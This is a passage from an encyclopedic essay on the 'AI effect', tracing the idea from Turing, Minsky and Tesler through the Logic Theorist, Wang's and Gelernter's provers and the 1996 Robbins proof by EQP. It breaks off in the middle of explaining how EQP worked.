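# The AI effect and the shifting definition of intelligence

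## What the AI effect is and where the name came from

The AI effect is the tendency to stop regarding a task as evidence of intelligence once a machine can do it. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to get machines to do what people need intelligence to do, and its practitioners have complained about the effect for half a century. By their account, somebody writes a program that plays good checkers, and people conclude that checkers never took much thought. If they are right, the field can hardly get credit for its successes, because each one makes the task seem to require less intelligence. Anyone who measures progress by the distance left to "real" intelligence will find that the distance never shrinks. Another possibility, less flattering to the field, is that people have learned something from the program. When a machine does a task by some simple route, that is a reason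 to think the task was a poor sign of intelligence all along and to stop using it as one.

Arithmetic is an everyday example of the AI effect. People once thought a clerk clever for adding long columns of figures without error, but they don't think the same of a pocket calculator. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) links the spread of calculating machines to the shrinking place of arithmetic in intelligence tests. The paper's explanation is that people call a behaviour intelligent when they find it exceptional, which requires it to be both valued and rare. Correct sums are still valued, but calculators have made them common. Spellcheckers may be doing the same to correct spelling, and search engines to encyclopedic knowledge. This explanation doesn't require anyone to dislike machines or to want to protect human pride.

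*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) gives a fuller definition. People assume that a task requires intelligence while machines fail at it, then decide that it does not after a machine succeeds. Both parts are necessary, because someone who never thought that arithmetic took intelligence has not changed their mind if they say so when calculators arrive.

### Three changes under one label

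People use the name "AI effect" for three different changes, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the others.

The definitions above describe a change in what people think intelligence is. Someone who once considered quick arithmetic the mark of a good mind, but no longer does, even in people, has redefined intelligence.

A second change is only in what people call a technique. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notebook entry *Artificial Intelligence*, writes that chess playing, planning and scheduling all once belonged to AI, or seemed to, and then became just part of computing. His example is a phone that plans a complicated route for its owner. Hardly anyone thinks of that as a conversation with an artificial mind, though AI laboratories once worked on the problem.

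The last change is to the standard for human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do roughly everything a person can. A critic raises this standard by saying in one decade that such a machine would have to play master-level chess, and in the next that it would have to hold a conversation. People usually accuse such a critic of moving the goalposts, which means replacing a stated standard with a harder one after a machine has met it.

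Any of these changes can happen without the others. A driver may call the route planner ordinary software and still think that a cabbie who knows every street in London is clever. A critic may decide that playing chess is not enough to make a machine the equal of people, yet still believe that chess takes intelligence in people. Relabelling in particular is little evidence of anyone's view of the mind, because the label "AI" has never had a clear definition. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people use the term as though it referred to a coherent set of technologies when it does not. Companies now apply it to all kinds of products, although route planning has lost the name.

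The shifting definition of intelligence dates partly to the proposal that gave the field its name. In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer project on "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College. William Rapaport's *Some Definitions of "Artificial Intelligence"* quotes one of the proposal's aims, which was to make machines solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans". The word "now" means that the aim changes as machines improve. Once a machine solves a kind of problem, that kind is no longer reserved for humans, and the field has to find another.

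### Turing and Minsky on explaining intelligence away

The idea is older than the term "artificial intelligence". Alan Turing, the British mathematician who developed much of the theory of computing, ended a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory with a section called "Intelligence as an Emotional Concept". He wrote that how far we regard a thing as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing's properties. If we can explain and predict what it does, we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence". One man might therefore consider a machine intelligent while another, who had worked out its rules, would not.

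Turing described a small experiment to go with this. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot reprints it in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* and says most writers on Turing have overlooked it. It needs a "paper machine", a set of written rules that a person carries out with pencil and paper, since hardly anyone in 1948 had a computer. The rules produce a not very bad game of chess. A and C are weak chess players, and B operates the paper machine. C plays an opponent in another room, who is either A or B following the rules, and somebody relays the moves. C may find it quite difficult to tell which one it is. Turing added that he had done a rougher version himself. C sees only the moves, but B carries out the rules by hand. B is therefore like the man who has found them out, and has much less reason to imagine a mind behind the same moves.

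Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, takes Turing's "emotional" here to mean what philosophers now call response-dependent, rather than sentimental. A concept is response-dependent if whether it applies to a thing depends partly on how observers react to that thing. Colour and beauty are the standard examples. A full description of a painting's molecules would leave out part of what makes it beautiful, which is that it looks beautiful to people. On this reading, intelligence does not depend wholly on the observer. Such theories count only the reactions of normal observers in normal conditions, and Turing himself gave half the weight to the properties of the object.

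If Proudfoot is right, the AI effect becomes harder to condemn, because a person who stops calling a program intelligent after learning how it works has not overlooked a fact about the machine that is independent of people's reactions. But a person who has read the program may not be a normal observer. Turing chose a weak chess player for the part of C, which suggests that he wanted the reaction of somebody without inside knowledge. The philosopher James Moor reads Turing's later and better-known test differently, as a way of gathering ordinary inductive evidence about what goes on inside a machine. On this reading, it can also be reasonable to withdraw the word "intelligent", because discovering that a fluent machine merely looks up its answers in an enormous table provides new evidence against its intelligence. Proudfoot rejects Moor's reading because it assumes a fact of the matter about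 whether a machine is intelligent, which Turing's "emotional concept" rules out.

Turing returned to the subject in January 1952, when the BBC's Third Programme broadcast *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (1952), a discussion between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Turing did not want to define thinking. If pressed, he said, he could probably say no more than that it was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". But he noticed that when people can see cause and effect at work in a brain, they stop regarding the process as thinking and regard it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work". He therefore suggested, half-seriously, that thinking might be defined as the mental processes we do not understand. His suggestion applies to brains as well as machines, though many later versions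 of the idea leave out brains.

Minsky, one of the four who had proposed the Dartmouth project, made the same point in the technical literature. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey he submitted in October 1960, he reviewed the methods then in use and asked near the end whether he had left something out, since none of them looked like intelligence itself. He was confident that programmers would eventually build powerful problem-solvers from complex combinations of such methods, and that nobody would be able to locate intelligence in any one of them. It seemed to him a question of aesthetics or dignity what intelligence "really is". To him the word seemed to mean little more than the performances "which we happen to respect, but do not understand".

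Minsky drew a comparison with mathematics, where people call a theorem deep until they really understand the proof. Then its content seems trivial, though they may still wonder how anybody discovered it. A program also seems trivial once understood, because its high-level routines only hand work to other routines, and the low-level routines that do the work are loops of trivial operations. But Minsky warned against concluding that computers therefore cannot think, because the same might be true of people. He expected that once we understand our own structure and program, we will feel less mystery and some of our self-approval will fade. For this view he referred readers to a report he had written in December 1956, so he was evidently thinking along these lines within months of the Dartmouth summer.

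Not all the doubters were outsiders with a distaste for computers. Minsky named Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program that learned from experience, as perhaps the only leader in this kind of programming to take a strong stand against the idea of machines thinking. Samuel argued that a reliable computer does only what it is instructed to do. Minsky replied that a programmer need not know everything that will follow from the instructions, any more than a mathematician knows all the consequences of a set of axioms. Samuel's objection, as Minsky reports it, did not depend on changing the standard for intelligence, since no performance at checkers could have met it.

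### Tesler's theorem and how it changed in print

The slogans came in the 1970s. Rapaport traces an early one to 1971, when the British researcher Donald Michie reported a suggestion by his American colleague Bertram Raphael that "AI" is just a label for problems "we do not yet know how to solve properly" with a computer. Rapaport adds that a problem then stops being AI when somebody solves it, but this follows only from Raphael's definition. Nils Nilsson's textbook, published the same year, defined the goal of AI as building machines for tasks that normally require human intelligence. Under that definition, a chess program can stay in the field for as long as people need intelligence to play chess.

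The best-known slogan comes from Larry Tesler, a computer scientist better known for cut, copy and paste, who later worked at the research centre Xerox PARC and at Apple. Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* gives it as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", the form most people quote. Tesler says in his online CV that this is a misquotation. He dates the the original to about 1970, calls it Tesler's theorem, and gives its wording as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

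Hofstadter's version is about the name of a field, as Raphael's definition is. It could be true even if nobody changed their view of the mind, as long as researchers lost interest in solved problems or handed them to engineers. Tesler's version is about intelligence, which it claims people define as whatever machines cannot do. A historian could support Hofstadter's version by showing that some technique moved from AI conferences into ordinary software, but that would not support Tesler's, which needs evidence about what people believed.

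Tesler was describing how other people think of intelligence, not defining it himself. He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so for them whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else. The theorem works as mockery of this habit of thought. Taken literally, it would be absurd, because if a machine could do everything, there would be no intelligence left in the world, even in humans.

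The one weakness of Tesler's account is that he gave it from memory, with only an approximate date. Garson O'Toole (2024), in *Quote: As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore*, listed the known versions of such sayings by date for the American Dialect Society's mailing list. The wording Tesler preferred first appears there in 2017, when Garry Kasparov, the chess champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, attributed it to him. Tesler is still the best witness to what he meant, and his explanation fits his own wording much better than Hofstadter's.

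Tesler's version also gives the effect a different cause from the one Turing and Minsky described. They thought people stop seeing intelligence in a thing when they understand how it works, whereas for Tesler it is enough that a machine did it. If a machine did something remarkable and nobody, including its makers, could explain how, people would keep calling it intelligent on Turing and Minsky's account but would refuse at once on Tesler's. Turing also knew of the motive in Tesler's account, but he kept it apart from his remarks on explanation. In 1948 he listed an "unwillingness to admit" that mankind could have intellectual rivals among the objections to machine intelligence that he called purely emotional, this time meaning irrational. He thought there was little point in refuting them.

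Pamela McCorduck, who wrote *Machines Who Think* (1979), an early history of the field, made the complaint a historical claim. She wrote that every time somebody worked out how to make a computer do something, such as play good checkers or solve simple but fairly informal problems, a chorus of critics replied, "but that's not thinking". The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly told Jennifer Kahn of *Wired* in March 2002 that when researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, people decide that it is just computation. His view is close to Minsky's, since it suggests that people stop calling something intelligence once it is no longer mysterious. It is unclear from McCorduck's sentence whether her critics were reacting to an explanation of how the task was done or simply to a computer doing it.

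McCorduck's remark is good evidence that AI researchers kept hearing that their successful programs weren't thinking, but weaker evidence that anybody revised a standard. The critics who spoke after a machine succeeded may not be the ones who spoke before. Suppose that in 1950 one philosopher says that good checkers would show thought, and that ten years later another says that a checkers program does not think. Neither has changed position, yet anyone who groups them together as "the critics" will think the standard has changed.

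### Who first said "AI effect"

By the 1980s the joke was widespread. O'Toole found "If it's useful, it isn't AI" in May 1982, "If you can understand how it works, it isn't AI" that September, and "If it works, it isn't AI" in 1984. Roger Schank and Larry Hunter wrote in 1985 that an AI idea stops being AI, in some sense, when somebody turns it into a useful system. The variants sound alike but differ in what disqualifies a program, which can be useful without being understood, or the reverse. Nearly all of them are about the word "AI". The attributed ones come mostly from people in or near the field, who had an interest in feeling underrated, so they show how widely insiders held the belief but little about how the public judged machines.

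None of these sayings contains the phrase "AI effect", and its origin is obscure. Tesler wrote only that "others" had since given that name to what his theorem describes. The software company Stottler Henke included the term in an online glossary by May 2008. *AI Evaluation* (2014), a survey of how researchers test AI systems, treats it as an established name for people no longer considering a task an AI problem once it is solved.

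The term is usually credited to McCarthy. The source for this is Edward Geist's *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race* (2016), which Wikipedia's *AI effect* cites. This is weak evidence, because Geist was writing about military AI and arms control five years after McCarthy's death, when the phrase had been in print for at least eight years. The evidence is similarly weak for a related saying, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". Three well-known books on AI, by Nick Bostrom, Melanie Mitchell and Mustafa Suleyman, credit it to McCarthy, but all three rely on the same 2012 article. The earliest attribution O'Toole could find is by Bertrand Meyer in October 2011, after McCarthy's death. Rapaport records an earlier possible attribution of a similar remark, in a newsgroup message of August 1992 whose writer had recently heard that AI is "everything we can't do with today's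 computers" and said this might have come from McCarthy.

So people were linking McCarthy with this kind of remark while he was alive, and he may well have made one, but it has not been proved that he coined the term "AI effect". People often credit famous figures with things they didn't say, and McCarthy, who named the field, was an obvious person to credit with a joke about its name.

### Search, heuristics and signs of ability

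To judge whether a change of mind was reasonable, we need to know roughly how the machine did it. Most early programs worked at least partly by search, generating possible steps and examining where they led. Minsky pointed out that any well-defined problem is trivial in one sense, because a machine that can check a proposed answer can try every possible answer until one passes. The difficulty is the number of possibilities. He estimated that the paths through a game of checkers involve about 10⁴⁰ move choices and those through chess 10¹²⁰, and remarked that a computer built from all the particles in the galaxy would still take impossibly long over chess.

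Programs therefore need heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search towards promising steps without guaranteeing success. One example is a chess player's habit of looking at captures first. Planning can shorten the search even more, as an example of Minsky's shows. If every position in a problem offers 10 possible steps and the solution is 20 steps away, a blind search faces 10²⁰ sequences. If the program can find four evenly spaced intermediate goals, it has to do five searches of 4 steps each. Each search has 10⁴ sequences, and because the searches add up instead of multiplying, the total is 50,000.

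Minsky would have said that we learn little by asking whether finding the four intermediate goals is intelligence or a trick that saves time. Critics of AI have often disagreed, and the more a machine relies on sheer quantity of search, the more easily they can say that it has bypassed the problem instead of thinking about it.

A proxy task is one that we take as a sign of general ability because the people who do it well tend to have that ability. Chess is an example, on the assumption that strong players are usually good at other hard things too. The inference is based on facts about people, so it may not hold for a machine that gets the same result another way. *AI Evaluation* describes the field as anomalous because its systems solve tasks "without featuring intelligence", and recommends testing specialised systems on their tasks and general ones on their abilities. If a machine plays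 superb chess and can do nothing else, an observer who stops treating chess as a sign of general intelligence in machines has corrected an inference. Whether that counts as moving the goalposts depends on what the observer said earlier. An observer who had said that only a generally intelligent machine could play superb chess was wrong, and should admit it before proposing a new test.

Four questions, then, are worth asking of any supposed case of the AI effect.

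1. What did people say before the machine succeeded? "No machine will ever do this" is a forecast about machines, and a person can give it up without any change of view about intelligence. "A machine that did this would be thinking" is a standard.

2. What did the machine do, and how? A program that proves theorems after its author has supplied the key ideas has done less than one that finds them, and a newspaper report may not mention the difference.

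3. What did people say afterwards, and who were they? A rival researcher, a defeated champion and a columnist have different things at stake, and a later writer's summary of "the critics" is no substitute for their words.

4. Did the same people change their standard, and did they give a reason for it? A reason that points to something they learned from the machine, such as how narrow its ability was, deserves a hearing. If the only thing that has changed is that a machine has now done it, Tesler's joke applies.

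## The Logic Theorist and early theorem provers, 1956 to 1960

In 1956, proving a theorem seemed a much better sign of thought than adding figures. The logician Hao Wang explained why in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960). Calculation follows exact rules that lead to the answer if followed long enough. The rules of proof are usually less exact, a search for a proof may never end, and even where a guaranteed method exists, it is often too slow to use. People seem to find proofs by shortcuts that depend on "intuition, insight, experience" and other things that are hard to imitate. Wang thought these differences had discouraged responsible scientists from trying to mechanise mathematics.

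The Logic Theorist was the first theorem prover to become known. Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, devised it in 1955 and 1956 with Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology. Martin Davis had already written a program in 1954 that proved theorems about addition, but he did not publish his results, as O'Leary notes in *Principia Mathematica and the Development of Automated Theorem Proving* (1991).

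### What Newell, Shaw and Simon claimed

The first paper on the Logic Theorist, *The Logic Theory Machine* (1956), contrasts the program's method with the systematic algorithms that computers ordinarily ran, and describes its heuristics as similar to those observed in people solving problems. In a companion to the paper on the program's first computer runs, Newell and Shaw wrote that it finds proofs "in much the same way as a human does", trying different methods and changing some of its processes with experience. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that a psychological theory of this kind should predict how well a person will do at a given task and explain which processes the person uses.

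The bolder claim comes from a later recollection by Edward Feigenbaum, who was an undergraduate in Simon's course. He told McCorduck that Simon came into the classroom in January 1956 and announced that he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine" over Christmas. The students looked blank. *Executable Archaeology* (Shrager, 2026) repeats the story and also gives a history of the program's versions. In January 1956, the Logic Theorist had not yet run on any machine. Newell and Simon tested parts of it by having family members and students act as its components.

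This was Turing's "paper machine", but with more people carrying out the instructions. If Feigenbaum remembered correctly, Simon called the result thinking. By Turing's argument, he should have been among the people least likely to see intelligence in it, because he had helped write the rules.

### How the program found a proof

The theorems came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The second chapter deals with whole statements joined by words such as "not", "or" and "implies". It has five axioms:

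- (A or A) implies A
- B implies (A or B)
- (A or B) implies (B or A)
- (A or (B or C)) implies (B or (A or C))
- (B implies C) implies ((A or B) implies (A or C))

Here, "P implies Q" is an abbreviation for "not-P or Q", so it is true whenever P is false or Q is true.

The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove. It looked for something already known from which the theorem would follow in one step, instead of combining the axioms in every permitted way until the theorem turned up.

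The simplest method was substitution. The program replaced a letter in a known theorem with an expression, and if this produced the goal, the proof was complete. If substitution failed, the program could try detachment. To prove B, it looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies B", and then had only A left to prove. Chaining applied to goals of the form "A implies C". If the program had "A implies B", it tried to prove "B implies C"; if it had "B implies C", it tried to prove "A implies B". It could also replace part of an expression with its definition.

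Detachment and chaining replace one problem with another, so the program had to keep track of its subproblems. According to Minsky, it kept them in a list and took them in order, trying each method with each axiom and each earlier theorem. When this produced a new subproblem, the program immediately tried substitution on it and, if that failed, put it at the end of the list. The program added each theorem it proved to its known results, so the order in which the researchers presented the problems made a considerable difference.

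Newell, Shaw and Simon added several heuristics to save effort. One test picked out known theorems similar to the goal, another chose subproblems that looked simple, and a third threw out expressions that were probably false. Minsky reported that none of these heuristics, alone or together, greatly improved the program's general efficiency, though some changed which theorems it could prove.

Theorem 2.01, which has a short proof, is "(A implies not-A) implies not-A". In plainer words, if a statement implies its own denial, the statement is false.

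1. Take the first axiom: (A or A) implies A.
2. Put not-A for A throughout: (not-A or not-A) implies not-A.
3. By the definition of "implies", "not-A or not-A" is the same as "A implies not-A". Replacing it gives (A implies not-A) implies not-A.

Anyone can check these steps, but a student may struggle to see that the first axiom is enough and that not-A should be substituted into it. The program found both by comparing the goal with the axioms and looking for a substitution that would make one of them match. Shrager, who ran a 1963 version of the code on a modern computer, found that this proof took 5,579 of the 20,000 machine cycles he allowed for each theorem.

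### The results, and how people received them

*Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957) gave the results of the first machine runs, on RAND's JOHNNIAC computer. The program proved 38 of the chapter's first 52 theorems. Most of the 14 failures came from limits of time or memory, but the researchers knew of one theorem the program could not prove and suspected there was another. Hand simulations at the time of the Dartmouth workshop in the summer of 1956 had led them to hope that the program would prove all of the sixty-odd theorems in the chapter.

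The 1963 version has similar gaps. It proved 16 of the 23 theorems Shrager gave it, a result he considers consistent with the original's behaviour. Within its limit, it could prove that a statement implies the denial of its denial, but not the reverse.

The program's most celebrated result was its proof of theorem 2.85, which was shorter and more direct than the one in *Principia*. Its programmers had not supplied the proof, so finding it was a real success. It is less impressive as an improvement on Whitehead and Russell's work, because they were writing a very long book and probably did not spend much time looking for the shortest proof of each minor theorem.

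Simon sent Russell *The Logic Theory Machine* with a letter dated 2 October 1956, which the Russell Archives' catalogue lists in BRACERS's *Record Detail for 3085* (2014). Russell replied on 2 November that he was "quite willing to believe" that a machine could do everything in deductive logic, according to BRACERS's *Record Detail for 3086* (2004). He is also supposed to have wished that he and Whitehead had known of this before they "wasted ten years doing it by hand". Man Without Qualities' blog post *Principia Mathematica* (2010) takes that remark from Hunter Crowther-Heyck's biography of Simon.

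Many accounts, including Shrager's, say that the shorter proof in particular delighted Russell. These accounts may combine two exchanges, because Simon did not send the papers on the machine runs until 9 September 1957, according to BRACERS's *Record Detail for 80426* (2011).

Russell's remark about ten wasted years may not be an example of the AI effect. It does treat the derivations as mere labour once a machine can do them, but Russell had done that labour himself and may have thought it drudgery at the time. His reply to Simon was about deductive logic, and he could agree that a machine could do all of it without taking a view on whether the machine was thinking.

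In another well-known story, Newell, Shaw and Simon sent the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* a short article on the new proof, with the Logic Theorist as a co-author, and the journal declined it. *The Logic Theorist and its children*, a Swarthmore College web page, describes the journal as "evidently unwilling" to publish a paper by a machine, but "evidently" sounds like a guess. *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?*, a 2011 post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, asks whether anybody knows the editor's actual reason and sets out the conflicting accounts. A rare-book dealer and a book on computational discovery both blamed the unusual co-author, whereas Wikipedia said that the journal had objected to a new proof of an elementary theorem. The post itself changes a detail of the story, giving the theorem's number as 2.58.

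The journal probably did reject the article, since the accounts agree that it did, but the reason is uncertain without the editor's letter. If the editor rejected it because a machine was listed as a coauthor, that was prejudice of the kind Tesler joked about. If the reason was that the theorem was elementary, a graduate student who submitted the same proof would presumably have been rejected too. The journal did not abandon a standard for intelligence in either case, because it had not set one.

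### Hao Wang's programs

Wang wrote three programs at IBM's Poughkeepsie laboratory in the summer of 1958. The first handled the same kind of logic as the Logic Theorist. It used a systematic procedure, based on work by the logicians Jacques Herbrand and Gerhard Gentzen, that takes a statement apart until it is obvious whether the statement is a theorem. Unlike the Logic Theorist, it did not use the axioms of *Principia* or search through earlier theorems.

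Each line of such a proof has an arrow in it. The line is correct if, whenever everything to the left of the arrow is true, at least one thing to the right is true. The program finds the first connecting word in the line, such as "not" or "or", and applies the one rule for removing it on that side of the arrow. To remove a "not", for instance, it moves the rest of the expression to the other side. Wang's own example is theorem 2.45, which says that if "P or Q" is false, then P is false:

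1. not-(P or Q) → not-P
2. → not-P, (P or Q)
3. P → (P or Q)
4. P → P, Q

The last line has P on both sides, so it cannot be wrong, and the proof is finished. Some connecting words split a line in two, and the program then has to check both. The program never has to guess, and it always finishes because every step removes a connecting word. If it ends in a line where no letter appears on both sides, it has found a counterexample, in which every letter on the left is true and every letter on the right is false.

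The Logic Theorist had taken 12 minutes to prove theorem 2.45, and had failed to prove theorem 2.31 after 23 minutes. Wang's program proved the first in about 3 seconds and the second in about 6. It proved all 52 theorems in under 5 minutes, and about 220 from the first five chapters of *Principia* in about 37 minutes. Most of that time was spent reading cards and printing, and the calculation took less than 3 minutes. Wang's program ran on an IBM 704 and the Logic Theorist on the JOHNNIAC, but the gap is too large for hardware alone to explain. Wang began his paper by comparing this result to the feat of the fairy-tale tailor who killed seven flies at one blow.

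The third program extended the method to the predicate calculus, the logic of "all" and "some". Wang counted 158 theorems in that part of *Principia*, and the program proved 139 of them without changes. Of the others, 12 needed small corrections to the program and 7 needed some simple preliminary steps. The machine would print most of a proof quickly and then pause for a long time, once for over two minutes, "as if it were thinking hard". During these pauses it was trying substitutions one after another.

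In his paper, Wang was scathing about the Logic Theorist. He wrote that there was no need to kill a chicken with a butcher's knife, and that Newell, Shaw and Simon had "failed even to kill the chicken". They had rejected standard methods such as truth tables, which check a statement under every combination of true and false, arguing that these do not produce a proof in Whitehead and Russell's sense. They had then defended heuristics by comparing them with an automatic procedure that would need thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45. Wang's procedure did produce a proof, and it took less than a quarter of a second, excluding printing. He thought it hardly fair to argue for heuristics by choosing such a bad alternative. He also preferred the word "strategy" to "heuristic", which seemed to promise an art of discovery but often meant only a method that might not work.

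### Was the task easier than it looked?

Logicians already knew that truth tables could settle any statement in the second chapter of *Principia*. Theorem 2.45 contains two letters, so its table has four rows, and a person could fill it in by hand in a few minutes. The later part of the book surprised Wang. No mechanical method can decide every statement of the full predicate calculus, but he found that all of the book's theorems in that area belong to a simple part of it for which such a method exists. These theorems had seemed harder than they were because few people had asked how much of the subject was mechanical.

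This does not show that the Logic Theorist was unintelligent. A person can think their way out of a maze even if the maze can also be solved mechanically, such as by keeping one hand on the wall. But because a mechanical solution exists, getting out is poor evidence of thought. To know whether a person or program was thinking, we have to look at how they solved the problem.

Minsky defended the Logic Theorist along these lines in his 1960 survey. He wrote that the program was not a brilliant success by human standards and had not surpassed its designers, but was still a landmark. He thought that Wang had missed the purpose of the project, which was to study how to solve difficult problems in general, using the theorems only as practice material. Wang had also made the problems simpler by changing the logical system. Wang's program proved everything from scratch, so it would slow down badly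 as problems became more complex, whereas the Logic Theorist depended on reusing earlier results. And because Wang's method was certain to finish, he did not have to decide when to give up on a line of attack, as every working mathematician must.

Wang himself had provided some evidence for this. One theorem with 13 occurrences of "if and only if" required a proof of about 16,000 lines, which he estimated would take five hours to print. He agreed that programs for more advanced mathematics would probably have to use earlier theorems, and that suitable strategies would help where no efficient general method existed. Minsky expected that a program for real mathematics would need both Wang's logic and the heuristics of Newell, Shaw and Simon. The main disagreement was about what the Logic Theorist was for. It was worse than Wang's program at proving theorems, but if it was a theory of human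 problem solving, its speed hardly mattered, and the way to test it was to compare its steps with those of people working on the same problems.

Wang objected to the Logic Theorist because it was inefficient, and he was not one of the critics who said "but that's not thinking". He was, if anything, more hopeful than most people about what machines could do in mathematics. He wanted to find ways of "buying originality with plodding", and thought that machines might reach surprising results by following paths that people were not used to taking. He answered the common objection that a machine could not write love letters by saying that it depended on the quality of the letter, and that a machine would manage the sort found in letter-writing manuals sooner than it would prove an interesting theorem.

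Wang's second program tested whether a machine could choose theorems worth proving. It formed and tested about 14,000 statements an hour, of which about 1,000 were theorems, and was supposed to discard the trivial ones. It discarded far too few, and Wang did not try to analyse the mass of results. A reader who had admired mathematicians for their proofs might have concluded from his paper that knowing what to prove was harder. That reader would have raised the standard for machines, but with good reason, since the same researcher using the same computer had just succeeded at proving theorems and failed at choosing them.

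### Gelernter's geometry program

Herbert Gelernter's geometry program, which ran at IBM from 1959, was closer to the Logic Theorist. It too worked backwards from the theorem, but it also used a diagram. Before trying to prove that two angles were equal, the program could check whether they were equal in the figure, and abandon the attempt if they were not. Minsky, who had proposed something similar in 1956, thought the results were excellent.

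The program solved more than fifty problems, many of them from school textbooks and final examinations. Its makers thought the average high-school student would find some of these quite difficult, and doubted that any but the brightest could have solved the hardest with the same preparation. This is a reasonable comparison of performance at geometry, but the program could do nothing else, while a bright student can use the same intelligence in a history lesson.

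People remember it for its proof about a triangle with two equal sides. Euclid proved that the angles at the base of such a triangle are also equal, and the theorem has long been called the *pons asinorum*, or bridge of asses, apparently because it separated bright pupils from dunces. ThatsMaths' *Pons Asinorum* (2012) describes two proofs. Euclid extended the equal sides and drew further lines to make extra triangles, which is quite complicated. A simpler proof, popular for about a century, cuts the top angle in half with a line and shows that the two smaller triangles match.

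The proof associated with Gelernter's program needs no extra lines. If a triangle ABC has AB equal to AC, it can be compared with itself, read in the order ACB. AB matches AC, AC matches AB, and the angle at A matches itself. Because two sides and the angle between them are equal, the triangles are congruent, so the angle at B equals the angle at C.

Pappus of Alexandria gave this proof in the fourth century, so the popular story that the program discovered a proof new to mathematics is wrong about its novelty. It is also doubtful that the program discovered the proof. Minsky later recalled finding it himself, without knowing about Pappus, when he worked out on paper what a geometry program might do. If he did, people have probably credited Gelernter's machine with Minsky's result.

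Even on Minsky's account, the proof was original in a weaker sense, because following the rules led to something he had not put into them and did not expect. It is harder to say whether the proof was also imaginative. Most people who admire it imagine someone lifting the triangle off the page and turning it over. A program that identifies triangles by the order of their corners doesn't need to picture anything, because it can compare ABC and ACB as two items on a list. Someone who admires the program less after learning this is responding to a relevant fact about how it works, though the proof is as short and elegant as before.

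## The Robbins proof of 1996 and the reception of computer mathematics

The proof that people credit to Gelernter's program is short enough for a schoolchild to follow, but the most famous computer proof of the following decades was too long for anybody to read. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share one. They showed that every map must contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries. A computer then spent more than a thousand hours checking that a map containing any of these arrangements needs at most four colours if all smaller maps do. An encyclopedia article, *Computer proof*, lists the theorem as the first major one verified with a computer program.

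Appel and Haken had devised the argument themselves and used the computer for the checking, so there was little reason to call the computer a thinker. Mathematicians instead complained about the proof, because checking a thousand cases may establish that four colours are enough but gives a reader little idea why. Kolata (1991) reported in the *New York Times* article *Computers Still Can't Do Beautiful Mathematics* that mathematicians had been used to sitting down with a new proof, following its logic and enjoying the clever parts. As computers took over more of the work, some of them worried that "the magic is in danger of fading away". They judged human proofs by the same standard, and a person who filled a thousand pages with cases would have disappointed them too.

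### The Robbins problem

The next landmark was a proof that a computer found on its own. It concerned Boolean algebras, systems that obey the ordinary laws of "and", "or" and "not". The smallest useful example has two elements, true and false. Another consists of all the groups that can be formed from the members of a club, where "x or y" is everyone in x, y or both, and "not x" is every club member outside x.

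In 1933 the mathematician Edward Huntington showed that three laws are enough to define a Boolean algebra. Two of them are that the order and the grouping of terms joined by "or" make no difference. The third is Huntington's equation:

not(not x or y) or not(not x or not y) = x

All the other laws follow from these, including the law that "not not x" is the same as x. Shortly afterwards Herbert Robbins conjectured that a simpler equation could replace Huntington's:

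not(not(x or y) or not(x or not y)) = x

The Robbins equation is simpler than Huntington's because it has four "nots" instead of five, as Hurd (2004) points out in *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture*.

The Robbins equation holds when its variables are true or false. If x is true, then both "x or y" and "x or not y" are true, their denials are both false, and the outermost "not" turns false into true. If x is false, the two inner expressions reduce to y and "not y". One of their denials must be true, so the outermost "not" gives false. The same equation holds in every Boolean algebra. Robbins wanted to know whether, conversely, every system that obeys his three laws is a Boolean algebra. There might have been a system that obeyed all three but in which "not not x" was different from x.

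Neither Robbins nor Huntington could settle the question. The logician Alfred Tarski worked on it, included it in a book, and gave it to students and visitors.

Steve Winker, who worked with the automated reasoning group at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, learned of the problem in 1979. His colleague Larry Wos suggested that he look for extra conditions that would force a Robbins algebra to be Boolean. McCune, in *Robbins Algebra Lemmas*, sets out Winker's results as a chain, in which each condition asks for less than the one before:

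1. There is some C for which "C or C" equals C.
2. There are some C and D for which "C or D" equals C.
3. There are some C and D for which "not(C or D)" equals "not C".

A Robbins algebra that meets any of these conditions is Boolean. Every finite Robbins algebra meets the first. If we keep combining any member of a finite system with itself, the results must eventually repeat, so some member equals its own double. Any counterexample to Robbins's conjecture would therefore have been infinite, and nobody could have found one by testing small systems.

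Winker found the second and third conditions by hand, using ideas from searches by Argonne's programs. Settling the whole question now required only a proof that every Robbins algebra contains a suitable C and D, but that proof did not come until 1996.

### How EQP found the proof

William McCune, also at Argonne, wrote a program called EQP ("equational prover"). He gave it the problem on 2 October 1996, and it produced a proof on 10 October. The program started from the Robbins equation and the assumption that Winker's third condition fails, meaning that "not(C or D)" never equals "not C". It then derived equations until one contradicted the assumption.

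The basic step is to use one equation to simplify part of another. To see how this works, take a second copy of the Robbins equation with different letters:

not(not(z or w) or not(z or not w)) = z

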